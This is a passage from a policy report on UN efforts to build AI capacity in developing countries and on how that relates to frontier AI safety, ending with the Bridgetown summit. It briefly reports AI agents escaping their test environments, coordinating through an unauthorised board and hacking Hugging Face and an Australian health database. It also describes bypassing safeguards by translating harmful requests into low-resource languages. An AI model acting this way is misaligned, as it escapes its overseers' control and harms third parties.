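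One part of the minimum capacity is moving ahead without the fund. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies planned a 21 September launch for an online tool that guides governments through writing and costing a national AI strategy, according to its programme for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. Lesotho is the first country to use it, starting with how to obtain compute when energy and water are limited. The tool can help Lesotho work out what it needs to buy, but the government will still need to find the money.

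### The capacity network

The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building connects institutions that governments nominate, such as universities and research centres. A UN adviser told a meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the network with a call to other states during a General Assembly session (Digital Watch, *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, 2026). Abdurrahman Habib, who leads a UNESCO-linked AI centre in Saudi Arabia, recalled that the first gathering was not on any official agenda.

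Published membership figures differ mainly because the network has grown. An Indian official listed 14 countries at the February meeting: six in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam), and Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. By 17 July, Guterres counted more than 20. A third figure, 19, probably dates from between those dates. All three are best read as counts of countries that have nominated a centre, not of centres, since a country can name more than one, as Brazil did with two universities.

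Six of the network's original 14 countries are among the 92 vulnerable states: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kazakhstan, Rwanda, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago. The network includes some of the countries it is meant to help, as well as countries with large AI sectors.

The network's members have adopted a framework for cooperation, and six centres took part in a workshop in Dakar. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to others. The network also plans guides for countries that want to set up their first centre. In New Delhi, India's representative asked the network to share training and examples of useful applications, and to help with infrastructure.

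Habib's centre is an example of what a member can already offer. Its online AI course for women aims to reach 25,000 people in three years, and 6,000 from 86 countries finished it in the past year. The meeting summary gives a completion rate of 89%, but 6,000 is only 21% of the 29,000 registrations it also reports, so the 89% presumably covers only the women who started the course. Kenya has used a version of the course to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

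Guterres's plan gives the network no budget. He expects universities, companies and governments to contribute staff, courses, data and equipment. This let the network start quickly, without waiting for donors. But members offer what they can spare, so a country that needs a server may be offered a course. The fund has no money. If it did, the network could help spend it well, but members' contributions cannot replace it.

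### Compute credits in return for market access

Guterres also wants to match countries with companies willing to help in kind. A company might provide training or compute credits, which are prepaid allowances for using its cloud service. In the United Nations report, he says companies could offer these at cost, or at least below the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

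This is the most questionable part of the plan. By the time the credits run out, a ministry may have built its software and stored its data on one company's system. Moving elsewhere takes money and engineers, so the ministry may have to pay full price. The company has also gained a customer and met the country's best graduates.

In the plan's favour, credits let researchers start work within weeks, and many would otherwise have no compute at all. Guterres adds the safeguards that countries must ask for the help and that it must fit their national AI strategies. However, most least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024, so the second safeguard would be missing where it is needed most. Matching should at least require that users can move their data and models to another supplier, and that the company states in advance what it will charge when the credits end.

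### Offers from China and the United States

Developing countries can also seek help outside the UN. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. More countries signed than had nominated centres for the UN network by February, but a signature does not show how much training, equipment or money a member will receive. China has also nominated a centre for the UN network, so it can offer help through both.

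The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. India joined in February 2026 and agreed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States at the same time. Pax Silica is mainly an industrial alliance whose members contribute assets such as factories, minerals, capital or a large market. Most tier 0 countries have less to bargain with, except perhaps those with important minerals.

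The United States is also unlikely to be an early donor to the UN fund. In September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios was not speaking about the fund, and paying for training in Lesotho is very different from governing AI. But an administration that distrusts the UN's role in AI has little reason to send money through the UN when it can choose its own partners.

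A government can accept more than one of the three offers, as India has by joining both Pax Silica and the UN network. The main difference for a government is who sets the terms. China and the United States can each move faster than the UN and supply their own technology, but each also wants to promote its own companies and keep the other out. If a UN fund can attract many donors, it would give poor countries more freedom to choose their suppliers.

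## Do development goals conflict with frontier safety?

Frontier safety work uses testing, safeguards and oversight to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. It competes with development goals for diplomats' time, and wider access to AI adds some risk of misuse. But the poorest countries want far less capacity than it takes to build a frontier model. Some of that capacity, especially the ability to test AI systems, is also capacity for safety work.

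### What governments chose before Geneva

The clearest sign of a split comes from the UN's consultation before the Geneva session, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The South African news site IT-Online reported that transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

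Capacity building's first place in the UN's ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. The consultation form, as completed by the OECD (2026), listed the subjects in resolution 79/325 and asked respondents to pick at most four as priorities for "urgent action". The UN probably based the ranking on this question. If so, governments did not rank the subjects, and first place would mean only that more of them picked capacity building than any other subject. A government could pick safety as well, and safety may have been a close second.

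The ranking that Tanner and colleagues report does not separate rich governments from poor ones or give the number that answered. If most of the answers came from developing countries, the result describes the Global South. If many rich governments answered, they may have favoured capacity building too, perhaps because it is the least controversial item on the list. The question was also about priorities for the Dialogue, and a government can worry about frontier models while thinking the UN is the wrong place to deal with them.

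### Where the goals compete

The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, so discussing data centres leaves less time for dangerous models. In 2026, governments also took frontier risk to smaller forums. On 23 September, the 15-member UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, and the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If developing countries use the Dialogue mainly for capacity building, others may settle the safety questions without them.

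Competition for money is harder to show. Guterres wants the Global Fund for AI to draw on aid, philanthropy and technology companies, while governments usually pay for frontier testing from science or security budgets. A foundation interested in AI might have to choose between the fund and frontier testing, but nobody has publicly pledged money to the fund, so it has not yet diverted any from testing.

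Misuse is a more serious objection. France told the Security Council that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Many developing countries prefer open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and developers cannot recall a model after releasing it. A UN programme that promotes such models could therefore weaken one of the main controls on misuse.

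Developing countries have their own reason to fear a conflict, because safety rules can protect the companies already in the market. A large developer can spread the cost of audits and documentation over millions of customers, but a start-up in Dhaka can't. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain market access, according to the UN News report carried by allAfrica. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. A newcomer from a country outside that group would face conditions it probably had no part in drafting.

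Governments can also cut off access directly. The United States temporarily restricted access to advanced American models in mid-2026, which prompted calls in India to speed up work on domestic AI. A country that has lost access once will be suspicious of any safety regime that lets a few states decide who may use a model.

Applying the most expensive rules only to the most capable models would partly address this concern. A company that adapts a small model for Bengali-speaking farmers would then face lighter requirements than a company training a frontier model. However, a small model can give dangerous medical advice, so some rules would have to depend on how people use a system as well as how capable it is.

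### Where they depend on each other

The argument that development goals and frontier safety support each other starts with the harm AI can cause across borders. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Scientific Panel described the incident in a September brief. On the day the Security Council met, the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

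Neither victim had to be a customer of the system that harmed it. Australia is rich and has its own cybersecurity agency, but a poorer government might not notice such an intrusion. Hugging Face is also one place developing countries would look for models to adapt, so a safety failure at a frontier company can damage the infrastructure that capacity building relies on.

Buying AI also carries a risk, because poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on, the Scientific Panel warns, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies that build AI still run many of the safety assessments themselves, so a ministry without its own testers has to rely on the seller's assessment or not buy the product.

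International rules alone would not solve this, because someone has to apply them. The Panel counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, but researchers have rarely tested whether they work. Even rich governments have gaps. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83% of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI governance in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

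Only some of what developing countries ask for would clearly improve safety. Regulators, testing laboratories and teams that respond to cyberattacks make a country safer, but coding courses and new data centres may not. Whether capacity building helps safety will therefore depend on how much of the money goes to oversight, which politicians often find harder to publicise than a new building.

### What the fund would change

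The fund is meant to move countries from the lowest of Guterres's five tiers to the next, which means learning to reuse existing models. Even at $3 billion, the top of his range, it would equal less than 0.4% of the nearly $800 billion the world was expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Dozens of countries would share it, so no recipient could become a frontier developer with its portion. The fear of spreading frontier development applies better to projects such as Oman's planned multi-gigawatt data-centre hubs, which the fund isn't designed to support.

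The misuse argument has some merit, because the fund would add a modest amount of compute, mostly in public institutions, and increase the number of people who know how to adapt models. But nearly all of them will use those skills for ordinary work. Anyone with enough compute can already download an open-weight model, and criminals can already rent servers, so the added danger is probably small.

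The conflict could grow, because the models available for reuse will improve. Tanner and colleagues report that the Scientific Panel found AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged. At that pace, capacity would grow 11- to 64-fold in two years, the shortest period Guterres envisages for the fund. If open-weight models follow the same trend, a tier 1 country could be running systems far more capable than those of 2026.

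The fund could also create more targets for cyberattacks. A clinic that moves its records onto a new AI service exposes them to attackers, and may have nobody who can secure them. Guterres could reduce this risk by having the fund pay for security staff and access controls as well as computers. The fund should cover these from the start, because a tier 0 government may not be able to meet security requirements before it receives any money.

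### Languages and local testing

The Scientific Panel published its second thematic brief, on AI capacity building, the day before the Bridgetown summit. The Panel argues that countries can gain AI capacity by using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, or building their own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that tools narrower than frontier models can also serve local needs. According to the UN Innovation Network, such tools have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

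The Panel found that developers have adapted language models at modest cost by combining open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. It considers data and the rules for managing them the most reusable investment, but also the scarcest. Better data can improve one model after another, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete. This gives some support to Lesotho's argument in Geneva that data should come before compute.

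The brief also contains the Panel's most direct evidence that development and safety overlap. AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Boechat adds that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. The UN Innovation Network's summary gives no figures for either problem, so it is weaker evidence of the size of the gaps than of their existence.

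Safeguards are weaker in some languages, probably because developers do most of their safety training and testing in a few major ones. Someone in any country could exploit this by translating a harmful request into a language with weak safeguards, sending it to the model and translating the answer back. A tester in Dakar who finds such a gap therefore helps protect users everywhere, if the developer fixes it.

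The Panel advises countries to test models in local languages, including dialects, before using them in public services. A health ministry could, for example, ask nurses to write questions in the words their patients use, have doctors judge the answers, and compare the results with those for English. It could also check whether the model refuses dangerous requests in both languages. A small team could do all of this with rented access to a model, without training one.

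A health ministry can test locally whether a chatbot gives bad advice in Wolof, but it probably can't test whether a frontier model would evade human control or help someone design a pathogen. Tests for those dangers need specialists, secure facilities and often the developer's cooperation. Xinhua reports that the Panel suggests countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by choosing narrower systems, while frontier models have effective guardrails before and during deployment. This is true of risks from a country's own systems, but choosing narrower systems would not have stopped a foreign agent from reaching Australia's health database.

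### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The summit aimed to close the gap between accelerating risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article, that more than 250 people attended from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society.

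Guterres used the summit to call for a multilateral AI risk management framework, which would include:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards
- a minimum of transparency
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for every country in carrying all this out

The last item makes capacity building part of the safety framework. Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses to learn from one another. This would revive an idea that the General Assembly left out of the Dialogue's mandate in 2025. He accepted that no single approach to managing AI risk would suit every country, and asked for comparable tests and common terms so that different national systems could work together.

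Xinhua reports that Guterres asked member states to develop the framework within a year. Governments can discuss it at the Dialogue's second session in May 2027, which falls within that period. But the call does not bind them, and his successor will have to pursue it. Guterres also did not specify who would carry out the independent evaluations or whether developers would have to cooperate.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted more direct power for small states. When asked, she agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, saying "It has to be a condition of the sale." Tan reports that she argued more broadly that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI cannot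 protect its people.

A cut-off switch is feasible for services that a government buys. The contract could require the supplier to suspend a model on request, and the government could block the connection if the supplier refused. But a hospital that relies on the model would need another way to work once the model was cut off. The switch also would not stop an agent attacking from a foreign data centre, or copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

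Liability covers some cases that a switch can't. If the company had to pay for the damage, it would have a reason to control its agents wherever they ran. Barbados would still need investigators able to trace the attack and a court whose judgment the company would obey. Barbados is also a small market, and a supplier might leave rather than accept expensive terms. Caribbean governments could bargain better by writing the same conditions into their contracts, much as summit participants suggested pooling graphics chips regionally.

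Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Boechat's figures from the Panel's brief support Smith's point about uneven use. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South.

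Microsoft has a commercial interest in this. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone* reports that Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, announced a $50 billion commitment to bring AI to the Global South by 2030, covering infrastructure, skills, languages, local innovation and data sharing. That is almost 17 times the UN fund's $3 billion target, though one is a company's investment plan and the other is a grant fund. Smith's two statements are compatible if testing and support grow along with use, but if Microsoft's products arrive years before the regulators, people in poorer countries will be the ones who discover the faults.

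Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded a call for such control from the leaders of Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Bridgetown meeting thus gave development and safety equal prominence, but neither the investment appeal nor the safety framework included a binding commitment.

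### The American position and its critics

The United States favours wider use of AI but opposes global control over it. Tanner and colleagues report that White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty in Geneva. Michael Kratsios went further at the Security Council in September, when he warned against global governance.

The US government does want frontier models tested, but mainly by its own agencies. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also have testing agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

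The American approach has practical advantages. Federal agencies have technical staff and legal authority over the leading American companies, while a forum of 193 states could spend years agreeing on a test that is obsolete by the time it is ready. But countries such as Kenya and Barbados would depend on whatever results the US government and the companies chose to share. They would also have no say in which risks to test for, and American testers are unlikely to prioritize faults that appear in Swahili or a Caribbean creole.

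The European Union's representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres repeated the warning at the UN in September, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Civil society groups from the South want firm limits too. In its submission before the Geneva meeting, the Global South Alliance asked governments to define "red lines", uses of AI that are unacceptable because they endanger human rights, democracy and society.

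Costa Rica offered the most practical plan for combining capacity with oversight. Its proposal for "minimal viable interoperability", recorded in a UN transcript, would have countries agree on a few common tools before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages. Countries could later recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. A small developer might then need only one test to sell in many countries, which would make safety rules less of a barrier.

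Costa Rica also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, in June 2026. Working with Washington on chips has not stopped it from asking for common safety methods at the UN, so other countries don't have to choose between the two. The plan could begin without waiting for the Global Fund, since much of it is agreeing on terms and forms. Testing in many languages does need money, to pay the native speakers who write the questions and judge the answers.
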